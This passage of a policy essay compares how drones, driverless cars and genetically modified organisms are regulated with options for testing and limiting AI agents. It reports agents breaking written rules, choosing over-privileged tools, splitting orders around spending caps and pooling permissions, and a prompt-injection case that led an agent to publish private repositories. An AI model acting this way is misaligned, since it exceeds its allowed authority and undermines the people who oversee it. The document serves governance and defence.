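American rules still depend heavily on case-by-case approval. Under Part 107, the 2016 rules for small commercial drones, most flights beyond the pilot's sight need an individual waiver, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed Part 108, which would replace these waivers and exemptions, according to DLA Piper (2025). It would cover uses such as deliveries, farming and inspection, but not carrying people. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*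 reports that drones would have to stay at or below 400 feet and take off from access-controlled sites with FAA-approved boundaries. Operators with smaller fleets would need permits, and larger or riskier operations would need certificates, so the FAA would no longer need to judge every route separately.

An executive order of June 2025 set a deadline of 1 February 2026 for the final Part 108 rule, and the FAA missed it. DroneXL (2026) attributes the delay to a dispute over whether drones or crewed aircraft must give way when they meet at low altitude. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to yield to drones in much of that airspace. Their pilots would have to fit equipment or keep clear, which would shift part of the burden of safety to third parties. The FAA sent the final rule to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026 (Harrison,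 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*), but the text was not public in mid-July.

A separate regulation, Part 89, already requires most drones to have *remote identification*. From take-off to shutdown, the drone broadcasts an identification number, its position, altitude and speed, and the location of its control station. Older drones with an add-on module broadcast the take-off point instead of the control station's location. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can pick up the signal, but only the FAA and authorised officials can match the number to a registered owner. Police can therefore find the person responsible for a drone without that person's cooperation, but a website owner usually cannot do the same for an AI agent.

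Drones also need a plan for losing their control link, because they cannot pull over as a car can. The operator programs the response before take-off. Typically the drone returns to its launch point, circles until the signal comes back, or lands at a chosen spot. A larger drone with a transponder switches to code 7400, which alerts air traffic controllers that the link has failed. They can then keep other aircraft away from the programmed route. The response has to be predictable as well as safe, because the procedure works only if the drone does what its operator said it would.

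### What Britain and Germany add for driverless vehicles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers issue permits for pilot passenger services in driverless vehicles. A permit covers a particular service in a stated area and lasts at most five years. If the service resembles a taxi or minicab, each local licensing authority in the area must consent, and ministers must also consult the emergency services and road authorities. California requires companies only to inform local officials, so the British scheme gives local authorities much more power over whether a service is permitted.

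Germany's rules add most on supervision and communication. A 2021 amendment to its Road Traffic Act allows driverless vehicles in approved operating areas if a *technical supervisor* is available, who can switch off the vehicle remotely and authorise manoeuvres but does not have to watch it constantly. When the vehicle cannot continue within its normal rules, it must stop safely, propose possible manoeuvres and send the supervisor the information needed to judge them. It must refuse an instruction that would endanger people and enter a minimal risk condition instead. It must also enter this condition if the radio link breaks or an intruder gains access to the link, whereas California lets each company explain its own response to these events.

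### Organisms that spread

The EU's Directive 2001/18/EC governs the release of genetically modified organisms, which can reproduce and cross borders after a trial ends. Under its step-by-step principle, a developer may reduce containment and increase the scale of release only if the evidence from earlier steps supports doing so. A plant might go from a greenhouse to a small field trial and then to larger trials before anyone may sell it. Each trial needs consent from the country where it takes place, based on an assessment of risks to health and the environment, and the developer must report the results. Consent to sell the organism lasts at most ten years and comes with a monitoring plan. If new information about risks emerges, the developer must act immediately and inform the authority. But the directive states that some effects may be irreversible, so withdrawing consent may not undo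 the harm. The decision before each step therefore matters more than it does for a taxi fleet, which a company can recall.

### What the regulator approves

The regimes differ in what they approve. California and Germany approve a vehicle for a defined domain or area, although California's permit also depends on the company. Britain approves a passenger service. Under the proposed Part 108, regulators would mainly approve the operator, while under the European drone method they approve the operation. Under Directive 2001/18/EC, authorities approve an organism, first for a particular trial and later for sale.

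The unit of approval determines which changes require a new decision. If regulators approved each AI model, as they approve organisms under the directive, each significant update might need new consent. If they approved only the company, it could update its models often, but regulators would learn little about what its agents do. If they approved each operation, the approval could cover a defined job, such as issuing refunds below a set sum from one account, and the company could update the model if it showed that the earlier evidence still applied. Someone would still have to define each job and assess its risk.

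## Permission: who must approve a test or release of an AI agent

A company usually needs no regulator's approval to test a general-purpose AI agent on the live internet, whereas in California it needs a permit even to test a driverless car on public streets. The EU requires approval for real-world tests of some AI systems, but it selects them by their purpose, and a general-purpose agent has no specific purpose. In the United States, federal review is voluntary, and the main state laws require large developers to publish plans and report incidents.

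### How the EU approves a real-world test

The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's archive of AI laws. Article 60 sets the rules for real-world tests, but only for high-risk systems. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) gives biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and employment as examples of high-risk areas.

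Suppose a firm has built an agent that reads job applications, ranks the applicants and emails those it rejects. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, so the firm writes a testing plan and submits it to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act in the country where the test will take place. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved, except in countries whose law does not allow tacit approval. The firm must also register the test. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 9* lists the information to enter, starting with an identification number unique across the EU and the provider's contact details.

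The test may last six months, and the firm can extend it by another six if it first notifies the authority and explains why. Applicants must give informed consent before they take part. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61* requires the firm to first tell them the aims of the test and any inconvenience it may cause. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The Act requires consent because a real-world test can have consequences for individuals, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 141*.

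Qualified people must oversee the test and be able to reverse or disregard the agent's decisions. For example, a recruiter would need to be able to put a rejected applicant back on the list. After a serious incident, the firm must reduce the danger immediately or suspend the test, and it remains liable for any damage.

Tacit approval stops a slow authority from blocking a test indefinitely, but it also allows an understaffed authority to approve a plan without reading it.

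The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended these rules in July 2026. It extended Article 60 to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states create similar schemes for AI in cars, aircraft and machinery, with a testing plan that the provider and the authority must agree on. The new article keeps the conditions on consent, oversight and duration but omits the one on reversing decisions, probably because some decisions, such as a car's decision to brake, can't be reversed.

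The Omnibus also delayed the requirements for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for products. The delay does not apply to Article 60, which is in another chapter. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are delayed, so it is unclear how far Article 60 binds anyone before those dates.

### An agent with no single intended purpose

The AI Act defines real-world testing as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider specifies in its instructions and marketing. The recruitment agent clearly has an intended purpose, and testing it requires Article 60 approval. A general-purpose agent might book travel, edit code and also be able to rank job applicants. If its provider markets it as an assistant for everyday office tasks, it is probably not high-risk, and the provider can test it on the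 live internet without that approval, even though it can do the recruitment agent's job.

Duties under the Act depend partly on how an agent is used. A customer who turns a general-purpose agent into a recruitment tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the duties of that role. Under the Omnibus, the original provider must give the customer documentation, an explanation of known failure modes and access for testing. But the original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use might be enough to do so.

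A provider that chose to follow Article 60 would still have trouble with two of its conditions. The consent rule protects people who participate in a test. The site owner in the first section, who received emails that nobody had asked the agent to send, did not participate in any ordinary sense. If she doesn't count as a participant, the rule does not protect her, and if she does, the tester needed her consent before the agent found her address, which is impossible. A company whose servers an agent enters cannot be a participant, because the Act limits that role to natural persons.

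The other difficulty is that some actions can't be reversed. A person can discard a ranking of applicants but can't take back an email that someone has already read. The tester could have a person approve each message before it is sent. That would satisfy the condition, but the test would no longer show how the agent behaves on its own.

Splitting the agent's work into jobs and submitting a plan for each one on the high-risk list would be more workable. This is close to the European method for drones, in which the authority approves an operation. The approach would leave out jobs not on the list, including most web browsing and coding.

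### Sandboxes, which fit agents better

In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests a system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. Article 57 of the AI Act requires every member state to have at least one sandbox. The Omnibus postponed the deadline by a year, to 2 August 2027.

Sandboxes are open to "innovative AI systems", which need not be high-risk, so a general-purpose agent could enter one. The company and the authority agree on a plan that includes safeguards and can include real-world tests. The authority can suspend the testing if nobody can adequately reduce a serious risk. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines under the Act, but must still pay for harm to third parties.

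The Omnibus also allows, but does not require, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, to run a sandbox for the whole EU. It would cover systems built by the same company, or group of companies, that made the underlying model, as many of the best-known agents are. Small and mid-sized companies would get priority. When the Commission proposed the change, it expected the sandbox to start only in 2028.

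A sandbox can also be too restrictive to test an agent properly. The processing of personal data in a sandbox may not lead to decisions that affect the people concerned, a condition WilmerHale describes as particularly challenging. An agent that issues refunds could hardly do its job under that rule. Because entry is voluntary, a company that needs no permission to test on the live internet has little reason to accept supervision.

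### What the EU requires of the model underneath

The AI Act regulates models separately from the systems built on them. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations has high-impact capabilities, which makes it a model with *systemic risk*. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

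The Commission may therefore hear about a model before training has finished, but the provider does not need its approval to release the model. A provider based outside the EU must first appoint a representative inside it, which is the closest thing to a precondition for release.

It is uncertain how far these duties cover a laboratory's internal tests. They extend to systemic risks that stem from a model's development, but the Act as a whole exempts development and testing before a model goes on the market. A company could therefore argue that these duties do not apply to an unreleased model, even if agents running on it have reached another company's servers.

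After release, the AI Office alone supervises most agents whose maker also made the model, while national authorities supervise agents built on another developer's model. The AI Office can demand access to a system, inspect premises, impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover, and restrict or withdraw a system.

For a few high-risk systems, mainly in biometrics, an outside body may have to check compliance before release. The Omnibus lists codes for the technologies that such bodies can assess, and code AIH 0401 covers "agentic AI" along with other emerging technologies that fit no other code. This lets a body apply to assess agents but does not require any agent to be assessed.

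### The American federal framework

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 60. Instead, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, sets up a voluntary review. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to design the review. They also had to develop classified benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of AI models and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

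A participating developer gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* describes this as access before public release. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, more precisely measures the period from the model's release to "other trusted partners", who get it early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The government may therefore get access well before the public launch. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14.

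Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that the signed text rules this out because it authorises no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. This limits what agencies can do under the order, but Congress could still pass a licensing law. King & Spalding quote a White House statement that government oversight of models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

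The review covers dangerous cyber skills, a narrower question than whether an agent stays within its instructions. It also comes late, at release, so it may not cover internal tests like OpenAI's in July.

Outsiders cannot easily judge the process. On 9 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, published a coalition letter that objected to a confidential process and asked the president to release the framework. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because attackers could learn from them and developers could train models to pass. It is harder to justify secrecy about the rules on who takes part, what the government may do with its access, and what happens if a model does badly.

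Later that month, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could look at internal tests as well as releases, which would go further than the June order. However, the accord is voluntary and gives nobody the power to refuse a release.

### State laws on testing and internal use

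California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new model by the time they release it, but they do not need the state's approval for the release.

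Unlike the federal review, the Californian law explicitly covers internal use. The framework must address the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight, and the company must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If an agent broke into one firm's servers or sent a thousand unwanted emails, the harm would normally fall far below that threshold.

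New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise relies on published frameworks and incident reports. Neither law requires a permit like those California requires for cars, and a company can comply with both laws without telling anyone where its agents will act.

State sandboxes come closer to the conditions for cars. Under a 2024 law, Utah can relax a state rule for a company that signs a *regulatory mitigation agreement*, which specifies the number and types of users, the geographic area and the safeguards. As passed, the law allowed 12 months, with one 12-month extension. Texas's sandbox allows up to 36 months.

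In January 2026 Utah announced an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions for common medicines. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could issue renewals in that class on its own. By the statistical rule that the drone regulators use, 250 renewals without an error would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1.2%. Whether that is low enough depends on how serious the errors are.

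Utah could write these terms because the system performs only one task, and the company had a reason to accept them because medical rules would otherwise have blocked the system. No such rule stops an agent from browsing the web, so its developer gains little from joining a regulatory sandbox.

### Permission from the owner of the system

A tester who wants an agent to work inside a company's private systems needs that company's consent, as well as any approval required from regulators. Computer-misuse laws, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibit intentional access to a computer without authorisation.

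This protects third parties more directly than any of the regimes above, but it works poorly for accidents. If an agent enters a system that its tester never meant it to reach, a prosecutor may struggle to show that anyone intended the access. The system's owner may still be able to sue for damages, but only after the harm has happened.

### Singapore's guidance for agents

Singapore has addressed agents more specifically than the EU or the United States. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, advises companies to limit the tools and data an agent can use, give each agent an identity, and require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also recommends introducing agents gradually and monitoring them afterwards. These recommendations amount to testing conditions, and they can apply to general-purpose agents. But they are voluntary,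 and the company that deploys the agent decides whether it has met them.

### Should release require approval?

One proposal would require a developer to obtain a regulator's approval before releasing an agent. The case for this is strongest when a release can't be undone, as with genetically modified organisms. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), anyone can keep a copy and build agents on it. Approval matters less when a company runs the agent on its own servers, because the company can withdraw it, though it may already have caused harm by then.

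Requiring permission delays tests and releases. Agents are improving so fast that a model could be outdated by the end of a review lasting several months. Delay can also hurt security, since network defenders want the new model too. A regulator could reduce the problem by approving operations, as in the drone regime, and by listing the changes that need a new decision. Giving defenders early access, as in the June order, would also help. A serious review would still take time, and a regulator under pressure to meet a deadline may approve a test or release without enough scrutiny.

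Requiring approval might also favour incumbents, because a large company can spread the cost of an application over many more users than a start-up can. Lawmakers often respond by exempting small companies, as California does with its revenue threshold. Such exemptions work poorly for agents, because a small company can build a powerful one on somebody else's model. Lower fees, simpler paperwork and priority access to sandboxes would help small companies without exempting the agents they build.

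Capture is harder to deal with because most of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that make them. A regulator that depends on those companies for staff and data may come to see the risks as they do. If the regulator published its criteria and decisions, others could check its work. Capture was less of a problem for the California DMV with Cruise because anyone on the street could see a stalled car, whereas a website owner may not know when an agent has caused trouble.

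The White House's free-speech objection has some merit when a regulator would judge what a chatbot may say, but much less when the regulator would judge whether software may transfer money or change a server's settings.

Tests that cross borders raise a problem that the car rules largely avoid. Under Article 60, the developer sends the plan to the authority in the country where the test takes place, but an agent running in Dublin can fill in a form on a Brazilian company's website. Requiring approval from every country the agent might reach would end live-internet tests. The country where the developer runs the test could instead apply its conditions to the whole test, and other countries could recognise its decision. Developers might then move their tests to the most lenient country. Minimum conditions agreed between countries would limit that problem, but the Brazilian company would still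 have no say in the test.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a laboratory and examine its models before release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed them in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his company to accepting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would accept them too.

The main advantage of such evaluators is that they could observe internal tests, which a review tied to release would miss. They could also read the original logs instead of a company's summary, and the dispute over Cruise's video shows why that matters. They can work while development continues, so they need not delay a release.

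Embedded evaluators may hesitate to report bad news if the company can end the arrangement, choose what they see or stop them from publishing. Months spent alongside the developers could also make them less critical. A contract could guarantee access and the right to publish, and a pooled fund could pay the evaluators so that no single company does. They would still have no power to stop a test unless the company or the law gave it to them, so they would probably work best as a source of evidence for someone else who can refuse permission.

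### Mandatory national rules

A company can decline a voluntary review, and is more likely to if it has something to hide. National rules would apply to every developer, including those that have signed no voluntary agreement. They could also replace a growing number of state laws with one set of duties. In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, according to Reuters.

A leading developer's support for a federal law invites suspicion, since the developer could help write rules that suit its own methods and burden its rivals. A weak federal law might also override stronger state laws. Congress could avoid this by letting states set stricter rules, but companies would then lose the single standard that makes federal law attractive to them.

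A law could set mandatory conditions for live-internet tests without requiring a license. Developers would have to notify an authority, state the agent's operating limits and keep a person available to stop it, but they would not have to wait for approval. The authority could require approval only for tests that give the agent more dangerous access. These rules would delay low-risk tests very little, and someone outside the company would at least know that a test was happening.

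The largest gap in existing regimes is in limits on where an agent may act. Binding limits exist mainly for agents with a defined job or for companies that choose to enter a sandbox.

| Regime | Permission | Location | Supervision | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 60 | Authority approves the plan, sometimes by silence; high-risk systems only | Testing plan | Qualified overseers who can reverse decisions | Registration and incident reports |
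| EU sandboxes | Company and authority agree a plan; entry is voluntary | Sandbox plan | Authority supervises | Sandbox plan |
| EU duties on models with systemic risk | None; provider notifies the Commission | None | No rule for individual agents | Incident reports |
| US order of June 2026 | Voluntary government review | None | None | No public rule |
| White House accord | None | None | Internal controls and an outside auditor | No public rule |
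| California's frontier AI law | None; company publishes a framework and model reports | None | Company's own framework | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk |
| Utah agreements | State relaxes a rule for one company | Users and area | Safeguards in each agreement | Terms vary |
| Singapore's framework | Company decides | Advice to limit tools and data | Advice to require human approval for high-stakes actions | Advice to identify and monitor agents |

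## Location: setting operating limits for an agent

A car's operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions in which the car drives well and sets out where it is permitted to drive. Nobody can yet say in advance which tasks a general-purpose agent will do well, and most of the doubts about setting operating limits for agents concern this problem. But a firm can state quite precisely which accounts an agent may use and how much it may spend, and most of the workable proposals deal with permissions of this kind.

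### Extending the domain beyond cars

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, from 2023, before companies sold many agents, borrows its main argument from aviation. Regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not flying vehicles in general. The paper calls assessing a general-purpose model without a stated use "intractable" because the model has so many applications, each with its own risks. It proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

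The paper describes a use under five headings: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, the protected characteristics (such as race or disability) of those affected, and the assets at stake. An assessor thinks of a hazard, fills in every heading, rates the hazard by probability and severity, then adds a safeguard and rates the hazard again. For a purchasing agent, one hazard might be a supplier's web page with a hidden instruction to order more. The application is commerce, the people are the firm's buyers, the harm arises through input data, and the asset is the firm's money.

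This produces a useful list of dangers and safeguards, but not a boundary. Software cannot check whether a payment counts as "commerce". The paper also leaves open how to estimate the probability of a hazard, which is the hardest part for a new kind of system.

*Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) recommends that researchers who claim an agent works across many tasks place that claim in a hierarchy of domains and tasks, because two "household agents" may have little in common if one moves objects and the other finds its way around. A company that says its agent handles office work would have to specify which tasks.

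*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a boundary that software can check. Its domain includes the physical surroundings, the sensors and the context of use, plus two parts that a car's operational design domain (ODD) lacks: who has authorised what, and social rules such as privacy. Inside the domain, an *autonomy envelope* sets the level of autonomy, the permitted tools and actions, and how long the agent may continue before a checkpoint. In the paper's example, a care robot has orders to visit three rooms. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the system blocks that visit and allows the others. A dim corridor is still inside the domain, but the robot must move more slowly there.

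For a software agent, the physical parts of the domain barely apply, so the operating limits are mostly rules on authority. This is an advantage when the model changes. Bensalem and colleagues point out that a new model does not change the structure of their scheme, although someone has to estimate the new model's failure rates. Likewise, a spending cap still applies after an update, even if the old test results are no longer very informative.

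### Learning the domain from records

If experts can't write down the conditions in which a system works, they could try to derive them from data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded situation as a point in a space of measurements. Every recorded point gives a new situation a score between 0 and 1, which is highest when the two coincide and falls with distance. The scores combine as

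α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αₙ)

so if two nearby records give 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest give almost nothing, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The situation counts as inside the domain if the total reaches a threshold, which the developer sets from held-back data and an accepted rate of wrongly excluding good cases. When a situation known to be outside scores too high, the method shrinks the influence of nearby records until it no longer does.

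Christensen and colleagues tested this method on artificial data and on an aviation problem. It could work for the parts of an agent's job that are recorded as numbers, such as the size of an order or the number of requests a minute. But it needs continuous measurements, so it can't assess the reason for a purchase. It also measures only resemblance to past data, so it could miss a fraudulent invoice for an ordinary amount.

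A list of permitted conditions does not specify how often each occurs, so two testers can stay within the list and still report different accuracy for the same system. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* gives the example of an image classifier that correctly identifies about 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs reports 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86%. A purchasing agent tested mostly on routine reorders would get a similarly inflated score.

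Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, doubt that a more careful description would solve the problem. A trained model responds to patterns in arrays of numbers rather than to human categories such as fog and rain, so the conditions in which it fails may be quite different from those that trouble a human driver. In one of their examples, an image recogniser mistook a mural for a bus. Engineers could not reasonably have been expected to list murals as a hazard, and adding them now would fix only that case. Ryan and McDermid worry that a long formal list gives false confidence. They would rather test the model to find where it works, then build safeguards for the conditions where it doesn't. They admit that they are unsure how feasible this is, and those conditions may change each time the model is retrained.

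The paper is a short position paper without an experiment, and it concerns machine learning in general, but its argument probably applies with more force to agents. A human sees the same invoice whether it arrives as a scan or a spreadsheet, but a model may not handle both equally well. It is therefore safer to set an agent's limits using conditions that other software can check than to rely on the model to recognise when it can't handle a task.

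### What the available limits do, and how they leak

An instruction in the prompt is a weak limit. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, gave an airline agent written rules. In 52% of tasks with GPT-4o, an older model, and 20% with GPT-5, the agent broke at least one rule that code could have enforced. Later models may well do better, but a firm that wants to rule an action out needs a check outside the model. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, propose checking each time the agent tries to use a tool, so that every action needs its own authorisation even if the agent received a broad credential at the start.

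For an agent, the closest equivalent to a road map is a list of permitted sites. A proxy, a server that all the agent's traffic passes through, can block every other address. This makes the agent much less useful for research or price comparison, where the best page may not be on the list. The agent can also still reach outside content and people through permitted sites. A code-hosting site stores files from anybody, and a web archive or translation service will fetch a page from elsewhere and show it under its own address. A permitted site with a contact form lets the agent write to strangers. Separating permission to read from permission to submit helps, although even a request to read can carry stolen data in the address.

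Limits on accounts are stronger, because the service that issued a credential enforces its scope. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers keep their code. An old-style access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository (project folder) the user can reach. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes only two tools, both read-only. The excess access is dangerous. A malicious instruction in a public repository reportedly led an agent to publish copies of its user's private repositories. A narrow token would have prevented that, but the user's next task might be to repair some code, which requires write access. Users then face repeated approval requests, and at one company they approved 93% of them.

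A firm can also restrict the kinds of action an agent can take. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the tools an agent can see as its standing authority, and proposes revealing high-risk tools only when the task calls for them. The harness can also check the details of each call, for instance by blocking the cancellation of a flight that has already departed. Other rules are harder to turn into code. For example, an airline might want its agent to offer compensation only if the customer asks. Hong and colleagues suggest a crude substitute that blocks the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation", but this would also block many customers with a fair claim.

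Limits on an agent's actions are hard to enforce when it has general-purpose tools. An agent without a "delete" tool can still delete files if it has a command line. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that fine-grained rules don't suit agents that operate a browser or a whole computer. The effect of a mouse click, for example, depends on what is under the pointer. Agents also choose tools with more privileges than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 544 scenarios in which six of eleven agents did this more than 30% of the time. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tries to correct this with prompts and training that teach an agent to retry at the same privilege level before escalating. That may make agents choose over-privileged tools less often, but it doesn't block them from doing so.

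Spending is the easiest thing to cap, since a bank or card issuer can decline a payment whatever the agent does. The cap delays any legitimate purchase above it. An agent can get around a per-purchase cap by splitting an order, and some commitments, such as a signed contract or a rented server billed at the end of the month, are not charged to the card until later.

Data is harder to limit, because database permissions control what the agent reads but not where it sends the information afterwards. Parkinson and colleagues therefore adopt a rule that no session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send things out or change them. Their scheme sets a price for extra access and multiplies it by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the forbidden combination already present. The multiplier is 1.5 when a session has one of the three elements and 3 when it has two, and the system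 refuses the third. The count doesn't fall when the agent gives up its access, because what it has read is still in its context. The rule would stop many data thefts, but it would also block an ordinary email assistant, which needs all three elements. It also can't track data that the agent passes to an unrelated program.

A log-in system can restrict who gives the agent instructions, though this can inconvenience a colleague covering for someone on holiday. Instructions hidden in an email can still bypass the log-in. A permitted user may also use the agent to do something they aren't authorized to do, for example when an intern who cannot approve a purchase asks an agent that can. Surapani and colleagues connect both problems to the *confused deputy*, an old computer security term for a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

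Limiting duration is simpler. Credentials can expire after an hour, so the agent must renew them at a checkpoint, but this interrupts long tasks. Some effects also continue after the agent has lost access, such as a standing order or an automatic email rule.

The number of copies matters because it multiplies every other limit. The system that issues credentials can count the copies and refuse to serve more, though this slows the work. Helpers that an agent starts may escape the count unless they need their own credentials. Copies and different agents can also pool their permissions, a problem that *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies across whole firms. For example, if one agent can read the payroll and another can email customers, neither can leak salaries alone, but the first could save a file where the second will find it. Surapani and colleagues found that one of the main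 gaps in existing designs is the lack of limits on what separate permitted actions can add up to.

### A limits sheet for a purchasing agent

In an invented example, a 200-person firm uses an agent to reorder office and workshop supplies. Mondaq advises that an agent's limits should follow a firm's existing rules on who may make which commitments on its behalf, so this agent would have roughly the authority of a junior buyer.

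| Limit | Setting | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Reorder any of 1,200 items in the firm's catalogue | Order system rejects other items |
| Sites | Ordering systems of 25 approved suppliers; no open web | Proxy |
| Accounts | Its own purchasing account; read access to stock levels and contract prices | Order system and stock database |
| Actions | Place, amend and cancel its own orders; no new suppliers, bank details or delivery addresses | Order system |
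| Spending | €500 per supplier per day; €2,000 a day and €20,000 a month in total | Order system |
| Larger orders | Draft only, up to €5,000; a human buyer approves and sends | Order system |
| Data | Part numbers, prices, stock and delivery dates; no free text from suppliers | Filter on incoming data |
| Users | Eight named buyers | Company log-in |
| Duration | Weekdays, 08:00 to 18:00; credentials expire after 60 minutes | Credential issuer |
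| Copies | Two, with one shared budget | Credential issuer and order system |
| Stop and ask | A price more than 10% above contract, or three refused actions in an hour | Order system |

Suppose the office needs 30 printer cartridges at €60 each. The total is €1,800, so the agent can only draft the order. If it tries four orders of €450 with the same supplier instead, the second would bring the day's total with that supplier to €900, so the system refuses it. The four orders would go through if the agent placed them on successive days, or with different suppliers on the same day. The caps therefore allow some splitting but limit the total spent. An agent under an attacker's control could spend €2,000 a day and would hit the monthly cap after ten working days. If each copy had its own budget, the monthly figure would be €40,000.

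The other limits reduce the damage further. The agent can only buy catalogue items from approved suppliers, for delivery to the firm's own address, so the firm could probably return much of what it didn't want. The ban on free text follows from the rule on combinations. Because the agent sees confidential prices and can place orders, it shouldn't also read free text written by suppliers. A human buyer has to read suppliers' notes instead, since the agent will miss one saying that a part is about to be discontinued.

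### Leaving the limits

Refused actions are the easy ones to detect. For example, if the agent tries to order goods for €620, the order system declines and gives the reason. Hong and colleagues think such refusals can help, because the agent learns what was wrong and tries a permitted alternative. Repeated refusals are more worrying, since they may mean the agent is confused or looking for a way around the limit. This is the reason for the rule about three refusals in an hour.

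A breach of an agent's limits is harder to notice when every action is permitted but the result isn't. For example, an agent might split an order that exceeds a limit into smaller ones that don't. Checks on single orders miss this, so the software has to keep running totals. A permitted web address can also redirect to a forbidden one, so the software has to check where the request ended up.

An agent's operating conditions can also change. If a supplier starts quoting prices per box instead of per cartridge, an agent that needs 30 cartridges may order 30 boxes. A monitor like the one Christensen and colleagues propose might flag the order as unlike any in the records. The agent might also notice that something looks odd and report it. That report would be useful, but Ryan and McDermid's argument is a good reason not to depend on getting one.

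In Bensalem and colleagues' design, the domain check returns yes or no. If it returns no, the system restricts the plan, hands over to a person or enters a minimal risk condition. A yes-or-no result is easy to audit afterwards, but its reliability depends on the information the check uses.

A minimal risk condition is difficult to define for an agent because stopping can itself do harm. Suppose the purchasing agent is replacing a late order. It cancels the old order, finds that the new one costs €620, and stops. The firm now has no cartridges on the way. If the agent had secured the new order before cancelling the old one, it could have stopped at any point without leaving the firm worse off. Databases have long dealt with this problem by grouping changes into a transaction, which either completes or has no effect. That doesn't work across two companies. The nearest equivalent is a second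 action that makes up for the first, such as cancelling an order. Some actions, like sending an email, have no such remedy.

A reasonable fallback for this agent would be to start nothing new, complete or reverse the current step according to a preset rule, and give a human buyer a list of open orders. Revoking all its credentials at once can be a mistake, because the agent may need one to cancel an order. But if an attacker appears to control the agent, the firm should revoke them all anyway and have a human buyer deal with any open orders.

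The designers could work this out because they knew the job. An agent halfway through moving a company's database to a new server needs a different fallback, and so does one filing a tax return. For a task nobody foresaw, the only general rule is to stop, which is sometimes the worst choice.

### Can limits on resources replace a domain?

Some would refuse approval to any agent without a stated domain, arguing that nobody can assess a system for every conceivable use. That argument is hard to answer, and Hong and colleagues provide some evidence for it. They reviewed 80 sets of safety tests for agents. None of the 55 for general-purpose agents stated rules for the agent's conduct specific enough to verify, compared with 5 of the 25 for agents with a defined field of work. They also examined 126 requirements for three such agents, an airline assistant, a car's voice assistant and a medical-records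 assistant. Code could enforce 74% of the requirements, nearly always through simple checks.

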